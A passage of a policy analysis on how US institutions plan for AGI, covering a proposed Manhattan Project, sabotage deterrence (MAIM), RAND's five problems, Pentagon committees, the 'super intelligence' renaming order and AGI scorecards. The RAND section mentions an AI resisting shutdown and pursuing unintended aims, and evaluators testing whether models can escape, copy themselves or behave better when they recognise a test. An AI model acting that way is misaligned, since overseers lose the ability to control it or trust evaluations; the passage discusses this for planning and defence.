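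The project's managers did not know how to build this bomb, and they paid for several methods of enriching uranium because they could not tell which would work. But they could recognize an approach that would not work. In 1944, measurements showed that plutonium from the project's reactors would start to react too early in the gun-type design Los Alamos had planned for it, and the bomb would fizzle. The laboratory dropped that design and reorganized around implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium. The managers of an AGI program would seldom get such a clear reason to change course. If this year's model wrote better software than last year's but was no better at planning a budget, they could not tell from the commission's definition whether their approach was leading to AGI.

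The lack of a test for success is more serious because of the powers that the commissioners wanted to give the program. They asked Congress for broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. They also wanted the secretary of defense to give a "DX rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a company must fill DX orders before orders with the lower DO rating and ordinary commercial orders. A manufacturer of electrical transformers might have to supply a data center before a hospital. Without a test for success, nobody could say when this priority should end, and contractors could always claim that they needed another data center to reach AGI.

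Congress could fix part of this without defining AGI. It could set intermediate tests, as DARPA did for driverless vehicles. It could also adopt another phrase in the recommendation, "U.S. AGI leadership", and require only that American models stay ahead of Chinese ones. Officials could check this every few months by running the same tests on whichever American and Chinese models they could obtain. But a program to stay ahead has no natural end, so it would resemble the long Cold War competition in submarines more than the Manhattan Project. Much of what the money bought would be useful whatever happened with AGI, since the military could use the data centers for other work. The undefined goal would mainly hurt Congress's ability to judge the program and, if necessary, cancel it.

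Some critics object to the goal itself, and a better definition of AGI would not answer them. In an interview published by RAND, Mitre said that a Manhattan Project "makes perfect sense" for someone focused on keeping the American lead, but that it might also spur China to race, which would make the world less stable. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* contrasts a sprint to a discrete AGI capability with a marathon to spread AI through the country. Horowitz and Kahn draw a similar contrast. Congress could adopt a policy of spreading AI without defining AGI.

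### Sabotage as a response to a rival's progress

Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Schmidt and with Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They predict that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's most dangerous AI projects rather than let the rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. The rival would make the same threat, and if both threats were believable, each side would hold back. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

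Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the reasoning in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. If only one country had superhuman AI scientists, it could invent and field new weapons faster than anyone else could respond, and it might even find a way to neutralize other countries' nuclear forces. No promise to use the system peacefully would reassure a rival, so the rival would have a strong motive to act before the system existed. It would also have the means, because the largest data centers are too big and give off too much heat to put underground easily, most AI companies have weak security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.

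Sabotage could include cyberattacks, model poisoning and, in extreme cases, destroying data centers or chip supply chains, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). The paper cites as precedents the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War.

Saboteurs could distinguish military from civilian work more easily in a nuclear program than they could in an AI project. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and most power reactors need uranium enriched to only a few percent, while weapons typically need about 90 percent. No comparable measurement distinguishes one data center from another, because the same building, drawing the same amount of power, could be training an office assistant or a system that designs weapons.

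This is why the critics' main objection concerns the red line, the point at which a state would carry out its threat. In nuclear deterrence the threat is to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence works partly because this line is clear, and that MAIM has no equivalent. Under MAIM a state attacks because of what its rival is about to achieve, so it has to judge unfinished research inside a foreign company. RAND's Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat would be credible and sees no obvious threshold for an attack.

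Defining superintelligence precisely would not be enough to set the line. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that there is no discrete threshold at which reaching superintelligence a week before China would give the United States supremacy. The size of the gap between the two countries is what matters. An American system far ahead of anything in China might look to Beijing like a threat to its survival, while the same system would be tolerable if a Chinese laboratory were a month behind. Each government would therefore have to measure its own progress and its rival's, and decide how large a gap it could accept.

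Even a government that knew which gap it feared might be unable to detect it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM proposal assumes. Satellites can count buildings and cooling equipment but cannot detect a training method that gets more out of the same chips. A government that relied on satellites could miss progress or mistake a large commercial project for a bid for dominance.

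The line also has to come at the right time. *Refining MAIM*, published by MIRI, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues that this kind of deterrence depends on two assumptions. Other states must be able to detect and interrupt AI progress at some level, and interrupting it there must prevent smarter-than-human systems. A state would have to attack projects that look harmless if the only visible signs come early, and the attack might not help if they come late.

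A simple calculation shows why the line matters. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100 and expects an 80 percent chance of being sabotaged if it races. Sabotage would stop it from winning, and it would lose 50 in damaged equipment and time. Its expected payoff from racing is 20 percent of 100 minus 80 percent of 50, or −20. If it holds back and nobody attacks, its payoff is 0, so it holds back. But if the line is so unclear that the government has a 50 percent chance of being sabotaged even when it holds back, then holding back is worth −25, and racing becomes the better choice. These numbers are invented, but the result does not depend on them. Let *p* be the chance of suffering sabotage if a country races, *q* the chance if it holds back, *c* the damage and *V* the value of winning. The threat deters only if (*p* − *q*) × *c* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *V*. As the line gets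 vaguer, *q* gets closer to *p*, and the damage needed to deter racing grows without limit.

The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues made a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country that halts its own program loses about as much as one whose program a rival destroys, so it has little reason to stop. In the calculation, this means that *c* is close to zero. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even against a country determined to race. The country would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, leaving less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. That would slow a rival and provide some warning, but it would not create the stable standoff that the comparison with nuclear deterrence suggests.

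Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM already has a red line, which they call an intelligence recursion and define as "fully autonomous AI research and development". They think sabotage would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival country were designing the next generation without human help. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not stated how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. Courts also apply deliberately vague standards such as "reasonable".

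Each comparison relies on something that MAIM would need but does not have. A blackout across several states is public, so the uncertainty is about how Washington would respond, whereas with AI the governments would also be unsure whether anything had happened. It is also hard to tell whether nuclear threats have protected the grid, because a rival might have had other reasons not to attack it. The word "reasonable" works because judges apply it to particular cases and both sides have to accept the result, but Washington and Beijing have no judge in common. Hendrycks and Khoja instead propose continuing talks between governments, with early, limited sabotage as a signal if talks fail. Talks might well narrow the uncertainty over time, but a limited cyberattack is a clear signal only if the other side knows which of its projects provoked it.

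They concede that a state could not shape its rival's expectations by threatening sabotage over "vacuous thresholds like 'AGI'". The intelligence recursion is a better threshold because it is an activity that happens in a few laboratories and comes before the result that governments fear. But this threshold is also absolute, because "fully autonomous" describes a laboratory with no human researchers. A company in which AI systems proposed, ran and analyzed every experiment while one employee approved the budget would not cross it, even though the company might be improving its models almost as fast as a fully autonomous one. An intelligence agency that wanted to know how much the employee really decided would need a source inside the company or an inspector.

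Speed is another difficulty. David Abecassis, the MIRI researcher who wrote *Refining MAIM*, argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. If Abecassis is right, they say, inspections could support drawing the line earlier, with a wider margin. That seems workable if inspections exist, but states would have to agree to them first, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to produce that agreement. Governments would therefore rely on the threat for a time before they had the inspections needed to apply it accurately.

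Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the danger of mistaken attacks comes from the race itself, and that governments would be tempted to sabotage each other even if no one had written about MAIM. This is a strong reply to the charge that their proposal creates the danger, but it does not make the line any clearer, and may even be a reason to want a clearer one. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a popular account of the strategy, would have Washington warn rivals about any "destabilizing AI project". A Chinese official who wanted to comply would have no way to tell which projects Washington would find destabilizing.

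### Planning for AGI without a forecast

RAND's proposal is far less demanding. Mitre and Predd published *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* in February 2025, and Mitre presented its argument to a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity the following month, under the same title. In that testimony, Mitre (2025) describes AGI as human-level or superhuman intelligence "across a wide variety of cognitive tasks". He offers no test for AGI and says that the pace of progress and the shape of a world with AGI are uncertain.

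Mitre and Predd argue for planning for AGI because it is plausible and would have profound consequences. They do not try to predict whether it will come in a few years, in a few decades or never. As with insurance, a plan that costs $10 million and would prevent $10 billion of damage is worth having if the chance of needing it is above one in a thousand. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, add that leaders seldom choose their crises. The attacks of September 11 overturned George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope for stable relations with Moscow.

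The same reasoning would justify a plan for almost any plausible disaster, so a government cannot use it to decide how much to spend preparing for AGI compared with a pandemic or a war over Taiwan. It works best when the preparations are cheap, as most of those Mitre recommends are, at least compared with a Manhattan Project. He wants officials to understand the current technology and military operators to experiment with the best models on suitable networks. He also wants plans ready for particular emergencies, such as a loss of control over an AI system or a surprise Chinese lead.

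Mitre and Predd sort the possible consequences of AGI into five problems:

- Wonder weapons: AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive military advantage. Mitre's example is a cyberattack so effective that the victim cannot strike back in kind.
- Systemic shifts: as armed forces adopt AGI, it might change the balance between hiding and finding, between precision and mass, or between central and local command, and so redistribute power among states.
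- Empowered nonexperts: AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that explains to people without training how to develop dangerous weapons.
- Artificial entities: an AGI might act as an independent player in the world, pursue aims its designers did not intend and resist attempts to turn it off.
- Instability: the race for AGI might lead countries to misjudge one another and start a war, even if the technology never delivered what they feared.

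Mitre offered this list to the senators as a way to check whether the Pentagon's next National Defense Strategy had left anything out. It can also be used to check other proposals without defining AGI. The commission's Manhattan Project is meant to ensure that any wonder weapon belongs to the United States, but it could make instability worse. Mitre sees a similar tradeoff in a moratorium on AGI, which would reduce the risk from a runaway system but might allow China or another country to get ahead. Threats of sabotage might restrain a state close to a wonder weapon, but they would do little about a nonexpert using a model that is already public.

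RAND has since used the same approach in a series of exercises called Day After AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how participants face an acute crisis that is also an early sign of a world transformed by AI. A simulated national security advisor then leads a discussion of its implications. Each scenario supplies the facts, so participants don't have to decide whether AGI has arrived. A paper of the same title by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues reports on a second exercise, Robot Insurgency. These exercises would lose very little if AGI were never defined, as long as each scenario specified what the machines could do.

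### Restating the five problems as capabilities

If RAND's planning relies so little on the concept of AGI, planners may be able to do without it. Someone who prefers to plan around specific capabilities could try to restate each of the five problems as an ability that an evaluator could measure, and pair it with a response. This works well for some of the problems and fails for others.

Measuring a specific capability instead of AGI works best for empowered nonexperts, particularly where the weapon could cause mass casualties. It captures nearly all of the original problem, because the danger comes from giving one kind of help to one kind of person. Researchers can give one group of novices an AI model and another group only the internet, set both the same laboratory task, and compare how many people succeed. The difference is the model's uplift, which is the subject of a growing body of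 biological research. An agency can decide beforehand how much uplift would justify new safeguards, without assessing unrelated abilities such as writing poetry or planning a budget. Mitre notes that knowing how to build a weapon is different from building one, so a good test has to include practical work as well as written questions.

Planners can replace the general worry about wonder weapons with a list of specific capabilities, one for each weapon. Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model that could produce the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans. This question does not depend on AGI, because the effect on cyber defense would be the same if the model could only program. An evaluator could test how well one copy of the model finds and exploits software flaws, and then estimate how many copies the company's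 computers could run. Whether the model would amount to a "decisive" weapon also depends on the enemy's defenses, which planners would have to study separately. However, the list can only include weapons that somebody has thought of, so a planner who tracks cyber offense and missile defense might not notice a new way to find submarines.

RAND's problem of artificial entities can be restated in part as a set of capabilities to test. Evaluators can check whether a model is able to break out of an isolated computer, copy itself elsewhere or obtain money, and the government can require stronger containment for models that can. But a model that is able to escape may never try. Testing what it tends to do when free to choose requires different tests, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would. A planner would therefore need to track at least two things, capability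 and disposition, where RAND has one problem. This takes more work but is more useful, because a model that could escape but shows no tendency to do so calls for different precautions from one that keeps trying and failing.

Systemic shifts are much harder to restate, because a test of one model cannot measure them. In the contest between hiders and finders, for example, better analysis of satellite images would help a country find its enemy's mobile missile launchers, and better decoy design would help the enemy hide them. An evaluator could measure both abilities precisely and still not know which side would gain the advantage, because that depends on how many satellites and decoys each country buys and how well its officers use them. In a paper on international security, OpenAI makes the broader point that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic change have often shifted the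 balance of power more than specific weapons have.

This is not a reason for planners to go back to AGI, because a general who learned that AGI had arrived would still not know whether hiders or finders had gained. Mitre himself cites Horowitz's earlier work on why adopting a technology matters more than inventing it first. Planners would learn more from war games that pit whole forces against each other, and from figures on how widely each military uses AI. Both are closer to what the Pentagon means by a capability than to what AI developers mean. A general term can still remind planners to ask how separate abilities add up.

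Instability depends on people, so it cannot be restated as a capability of an AI system. Mitre told the senators that nations' perceptions of whether AGI is feasible could become as critical as the technology itself. The collection by Kreps and colleagues includes differing views on whether the greatest risk lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the speed of the race, and no test of a model could settle that. An analyst who wanted warning of a crisis would watch what governments say and do. Signs might include a rival putting data centers under military guard, cutting off contact between its scientists and foreign ones, or rehearsing attacks on chip factories.

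Planners may need to keep the word AGI for one purpose, reporting what rival leaders believe, even if the term is as vacuous as Hendrycks and Khoja say. If Chinese leaders came to believe that an American company was six months from AGI, an intelligence officer would have to report that belief in the leaders' own terms and find out what they meant by AGI. Replacing the term with a list of tested capabilities would describe the technology more accurately, but the report would be a less accurate account of what the leaders believed.

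Some preparations against instability require no view about the technology. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course its development takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Frelinger and Mueller would make the country's AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. A country whose data centers and armed forces could survive an attack would have less reason to panic at a rival's announcement, true or false. But "resilience" has the same weakness as older capabilities-based plans, since almost any spending can count toward it, and someone would still have to decide which attacks the country should be able to withstand.

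## AGI and "super intelligence" in United States law and orders

RAND can run exercises on AGI without settling what it means, partly because nobody has to act on the results. Officials who carry out a statute or a presidential order need to know what it covers and when they have complied. In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee that would, among other tasks, prepare for AGI, but it did not define the term. In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and gave the new term the same definition as the old one.

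### The Pentagon's steering committee

The committee began as *S. 2604* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by Mike Rounds of South Dakota that would have named it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. Rounds defined AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", in contrast to narrow systems designed for specific tasks. This definition required only "potential", and only across "most" tasks. A model that falls short today might match people after more training or with better tools, and the bill had no test for how much potential was enough.

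Congress adopted the idea in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets defense policy, but without Rounds's definition of AGI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) mentions AGI in four of the committee's six tasks but defines only two terms: "artificial intelligence", which takes its meaning from an earlier defense law, and "innovation ecosystem", which appears once outside its own definition. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025), a news report on the bill, explains AGI with a description from IBM. That description is stricter than Rounds's because it requires a system to match people "across any task".

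The committee must:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that "approach or achieve" AGI;
- forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI, such as AI agents, brain-inspired computing and new chip designs;
- assess where adversaries are heading with AI, including any attempt to develop AGI;
- analyze how advanced or general-purpose AI in Pentagon networks might affect future commanders;
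- develop a strategy for adopting such AI, with ways for humans to override it, an estimate of the money and staff required, and measurable goals;
- analyze the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI, including AGI, and develop ways to counter it.

The secretary of defense had until April 1, 2026 to set up the committee. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair it, and its members include four under secretaries and the second-ranking officers of the armed services. The committee must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must report to Congress on all six tasks by January 31, 2027, and publish the unclassified part of the report. The committee's authority ends on December 31, 2027.

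Congress made the committee less dependent on AGI when it rewrote the bill. Rounds wanted a strategy for adopting AGI, including ways to finance it through loans or purchase commitments. Officers who thought AGI was decades away would have had little to put in such a strategy. The enacted version covers any system "more advanced than any existing" one, so members can start with next year's models. The boundary moves, because a model no longer qualifies once a company has built it, but this is a minor problem for a committee that only writes plans.

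The missing definition matters more for the assessment of adversaries. If the committee has to report whether Chinese companies are trying to develop AGI, its answer will depend on the definition it uses. If AGI means the skill of a median adult at most cognitive tasks, nearly every large Chinese AI developer is probably trying. If it means a system that surpasses the best humans at everything, far fewer may be. Members of Congress could not compare the committee's answer with an intelligence agency's unless both stated their definitions. The committee will have a similar problem with the measurable goals that Congress wants as a basis for Pentagon budget decisions, because neither "advanced" nor "general purpose" has a specified measure.

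Senator Jim Banks of Indiana has suggested questions that the committee could usefully study anyway. His letter to the secretary, reproduced in his office's *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), asked how well the United States can predict a Chinese model's abilities before its release, and how large the gap between the two countries is in model performance and training compute. He asked whether power supplies, cooling or chip deliveries would reveal a secret data center. He also asked whether AI could become good enough at AI research to give one side a lasting lead, and how anyone would detect that China was close.

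An analyst could work on all of these without deciding what AGI is. Banks uses the term in only one of his questions, about how China's scientists and policymakers think about "so-called artificial general intelligence or artificial superintelligence". The analyst needs the terms for that question, but with the meaning Chinese officials give them.

It is unclear whether the committee has taken up any of this. Banks asked for a staff briefing within 60 days of his March letter. *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), found no public sign by June 30 that the Pentagon had set up the committee or that it had met. The committee does not seem to have announced a meeting or published anything by late November either. This is weak evidence of inactivity, because Congress did not require the Pentagon to announce the committee's creation or its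 meetings.

Basumallik and colleagues also point to practical weaknesses in the committee. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, and it may meet only three or four times before its report is due. Its members are busy and might send subordinates, who could write a report that satisfies Congress but postpones the hard disagreements.

A well-defined subject would not have prevented this. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) describes an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's strategy for the responsible use of AI were incomplete. The office in charge had filled three of its ten positions as of February, and a working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The auditors warned that the council could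 stop meeting again because it had no charter stating its duties or how often it should meet. The law requires the steering committee to meet quarterly, so it is better protected against such a lapse.

By contrast, RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds of simulations while trying to move "beyond definitional disagreements", and it has researchers whose job is to do this. Whether the steering committee produces anything useful will probably depend more on who does its work than on how its members define AGI.

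### Assessing the systems already in use

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), part of the same act, requires the Pentagon to assess particular AI systems and does not mention AGI. By June 1, 2027, a team led by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer must write a standard framework for testing, documenting and securing AI models. The defense secretary must use it to assess every "major artificial intelligence system" in the department by January 1, 2028.

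An official can identify those systems. Each must have at least 500 users in the department per year. It must be part of, or materially affect, an information system that the government rates as high-impact or whose compromise would do serious harm. It must also support military operations or another function of the department, a condition that excludes very few systems. Systems still in research or testing do not count. An administrator can look up the number of users, and agencies already rate their information systems by the harm a breach would cause.

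Like the missile treaty of 1987, Section 1533 is precise but leaves out some of what matters. The number of users is a poor guide to how dangerous a system is, and Basumallik and colleagues observe that some of the most powerful systems might be available to only a few users. A personnel tool with 40,000 users could need an assessment, while a model that 30 cyber operators used to plan attacks would not.

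Section 1533 does not mention AGI, but parts of it are still imprecise. Congress set no minimum standard of performance, and Basumallik and colleagues note that it left phrases such as "ultimate use case-based risk" undefined. They also think the schedule may be too slow. The Pentagon has two years to complete the assessments, while developers release new frontier models, the most capable of their time, many times a year. Section 1533 also covers only the Pentagon's own systems, so Chinese models and models that nobody has built yet are left to the steering committee.

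Neither section tells the Pentagon to track named abilities such as cyber offense. Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina proposed something closer to this in June 2026, in his proposed amendment to the fiscal 2027 defense bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It would define AGI as systems that match or exceed human experts across a wide variety of domains, including cyber offense, persuasion, self-improvement, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear applications. The Pentagon would also maintain its own definitions of several tiers of AGI, based on the abilities that matter most for national security, and use them to decide what intelligence to collect and what to buy.

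Harrigan's definition would be more useful than Rounds's, because intelligence officers would know which abilities to ask about. The definition is still ambiguous, since a system that beats experts at cyber offense and biology but cannot persuade people might or might not cover a "wide variety" of domains. The tiers could settle such cases, and the Pentagon could revise them without a new law. But each tier would group several abilities together, and AI abilities improve at different rates. If a model met the third tier's standard for cyber offense but only the first tier's for biology, officials would have to choose a tier or report the two abilities separately, which would make the tier unnecessary.

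### The change from AI to "super intelligence"

Trump promoted the new name at the United Nations General Assembly on September 22, 2026, saying that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to the order, today's best systems do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence, so the old name no longer conveys their promise. Hindustan Times, which printed the full text, attributes the change to AI's growing unpopularity, citing worries about electricity prices and jobs, and a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 percent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI.

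The administration has a point that "artificial intelligence", a seventy-year-old name, covers so many technologies that it gives a planner very little information. But "artificial" is accurate for every AI system because it describes only where a system comes from, while "super" describes a level of ability that at most some systems have. Most researchers already reserve "super intelligence" for AI far beyond human ability. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, an article for the news site Defense One, describes the change as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art.

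Under the order, agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other writing that is not a statute. For now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. The order borrows a definition of AI from federal law that covers machine-based systems which make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives set by people. In official usage, "Super Intelligence" therefore includes ordinary spam filters, which make predictions of this kind. Trump's January 2025 order on AI used the same definition for "AI", as the notes to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* show.

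*What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, concludes that the order changes very little for most companies in the immediate future. The order amends no statute, imposes no obligations on private parties and carries no penalty. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has announced that it is updating its communications. The firm still advises companies to choose their words carefully in proposals and filings, because Trump also told the executive branch not to "acknowledge" the old terms. On October 8 he wrote that the White House considers people "THE ENEMY" if they use "artificial intelligence" instead of the new name.

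### Two meanings in official documents

Pentagon staff must now use "SI" in new documents but do not have to rewrite old ones. The Department of War (2026) memo of January 9, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, can therefore keep its title, as can the White House's June order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee can also keep its name, because Congress set it by statute. GAO is part of Congress, so its auditors can still write "responsible AI," while the Pentagon offices they audit will write "responsible SI" in their replies. Anyone looking for all of the department's policies on the subject will have to search for both "AI" and "SI."

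"Super intelligence" causes more trouble than the inconsistent titles for the secretary of defense, because it can refer to two different things. Section 1535 assigns duties to the secretary of defense and Banks addressed his letter to the secretary of war, but readers understand that both titles refer to the same person. The January memo refers to "AI-enabled warfare", which could include software that sorts drone footage or predicts when an engine will need repair. If a later memo told commanders to prepare for SI-enabled warfare, some might plan to use software they already had, and others might prepare for an opponent that no human could follow.

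The steering committee could run into this problem in its January report, because Banks asked how China views the opportunities and risks of artificial superintelligence. If the report follows the order's definition, an answer about "super intelligence" might describe Chinese views of either a hypothetical machine or facial recognition cameras. The committee could avoid the confusion by spelling out "systems far more capable than humans", but it would have to do so every time because the older meaning is still used outside the government. AI that meets the order's definition has existed for decades, yet experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year, according to the headline of Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, published by Defense One on November 19.

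Readers might learn to distinguish the official label "super intelligence" from the technical term "superintelligence", but the two sound the same when spoken. On September 23 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", as MeriTalk spelled it. A diplomat who knew only the technical term would have heard a refusal to cooperate on the most dangerous kind of AI yet imagined. In Trump's sense, Kratsios was rejecting global regulation of AI in general. A government could reject rules for all AI and still want an agreement about machines that might escape human control, but it would need separate terms to explain this.

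Trump told the General Assembly that he hoped the rest of the world would adopt the new name, MeriTalk reports, but his order applies only to the American executive branch. Chinese officials could therefore keep saying AI in talks where the American delegates say SI. Using different names need not harm the talks if the delegates agree on an agenda. But if they ever negotiated limits on "super intelligence", they would have to define it as carefully as the 1987 treaty defined range.

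Officials still discuss specific problems under the new name. On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, described its work in an interview covered by MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He discussed testing models before release, outside security audits, and ways for the government to check companies' safety claims itself. He also urged companies to address their data centers' electricity and water use. The group can work on all of these without defining super intelligence, but its name doesn't help it decide whether to prioritize the loss of human control over AI or utility bills.

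Six technology companies signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on the same day as the order. According to Arnold & Porter, it calls for controls and audits at every company that trains and deploys frontier models. The controls would monitor the models' capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The accord has "Super Intelligence" in its title, while its commitments refer to particular models and dangers.

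### The pending definition

Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until November 28, to propose legislative language defining "super intelligence". No draft seems to have become public by then, though Kratsios may have delivered one privately, since the order doesn't require publication. On the day of the deadline, Trump posted that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, would soon make the term mandatory, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule would probably require formal rulemaking, and that opponents could challenge it in court as compelled speech.

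Kratsios has little to base the definition on. It is supposed to reflect the capabilities described in the order, but these include the power to "amplify human ingenuity" and "unlock new forms of creativity", and there is no agreed test for either.

He also has to decide how much the term should cover. If he keeps it as broad as the current definition of AI, Congress would get a new name for AI, and the government would still lack a legal term for systems far beyond human ability. A narrow definition could supply that term. But Trump also asked for any amendments needed to existing laws that refer to AI. If Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" with the narrow term in Section 1533, the Pentagon would no longer have to assess most of the software its staff use, and might have nothing to assess at all.

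## Attempts to turn AGI into a measurement

Kratsios could draw on several attempts by researchers and companies to measure AGI, or general ability more broadly. These include a scorecard of mental abilities, a set of puzzle games, a contract between two companies and an index that combines dozens of tests. A planner could rely on such a measurement only if different assessors got the same result and a change in the result meant a change in some danger.

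### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct reply to the complaint that AGI has no agreed meaning. It defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its co-authors include Schmidt, Marcus and Khoja. Khoja and Hendrycks have also argued together that AGI is too vacuous a threshold for threats of sabotage.

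To make this testable, Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed by giving people many different mental tests and grouping the tests on which the same people tended to do well. Their version has ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points divided among narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for working out a rule from examples, 2 for deduction, 2 for inferring what other people know or believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to feedback. A system that earns all 100 points counts as AGI.

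The table gives their scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. The last two columns are invented examples of how models with equal totals can differ.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Invented model A | Invented model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 10 | 2 |
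| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **60** | **60** |

Two models could both score 60 but be suited to different tasks. Model A reasons well and remembers what it learned last week, but it cannot see or hear. It could spend a month studying a power company's software for flaws. Model B reasons poorly and forgets everything between sessions, but it understands speech, recognizes images and responds quickly. It would be more useful for imitating an officer's voice on the telephone or sorting drone footage. An official who knew only the score could not tell whether to warn network defenders or the people who answer the phones.

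The equal totals of models A and B also depend on the weights. If a planner left out vision, hearing and speed as irrelevant, model A would have 60 of the remaining 70 points (86 percent) and model B would have 33 (47 percent). Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a system could score 90 overall with no long-term memory, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

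The profile is more informative than the total, but each ability stops earning points at roughly the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already has all 10 points for mathematics, so GPT-6 Astra could not score higher, even though OpenAI reports that it scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out specialist know-how, including the skills that would matter most in an attack on a power grid, because they wanted to define human-level AI. They separately define "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which could carry out sophisticated campaigns against critical infrastructure. They write that either could arrive before or after AGI.

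Assessors could also disagree about a score. The definition is a list of tasks with examples, and anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the exact questions, but Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people may publish different estimates. Such differences do little harm in a research paper, but if a treaty took effect at 90 points, one government's assessors might award 88 and another's 91. Raising the threshold to 100 would make the result depend on minor skills, since the tasks include keeping a musical beat and drawing circles quickly with a mouse.

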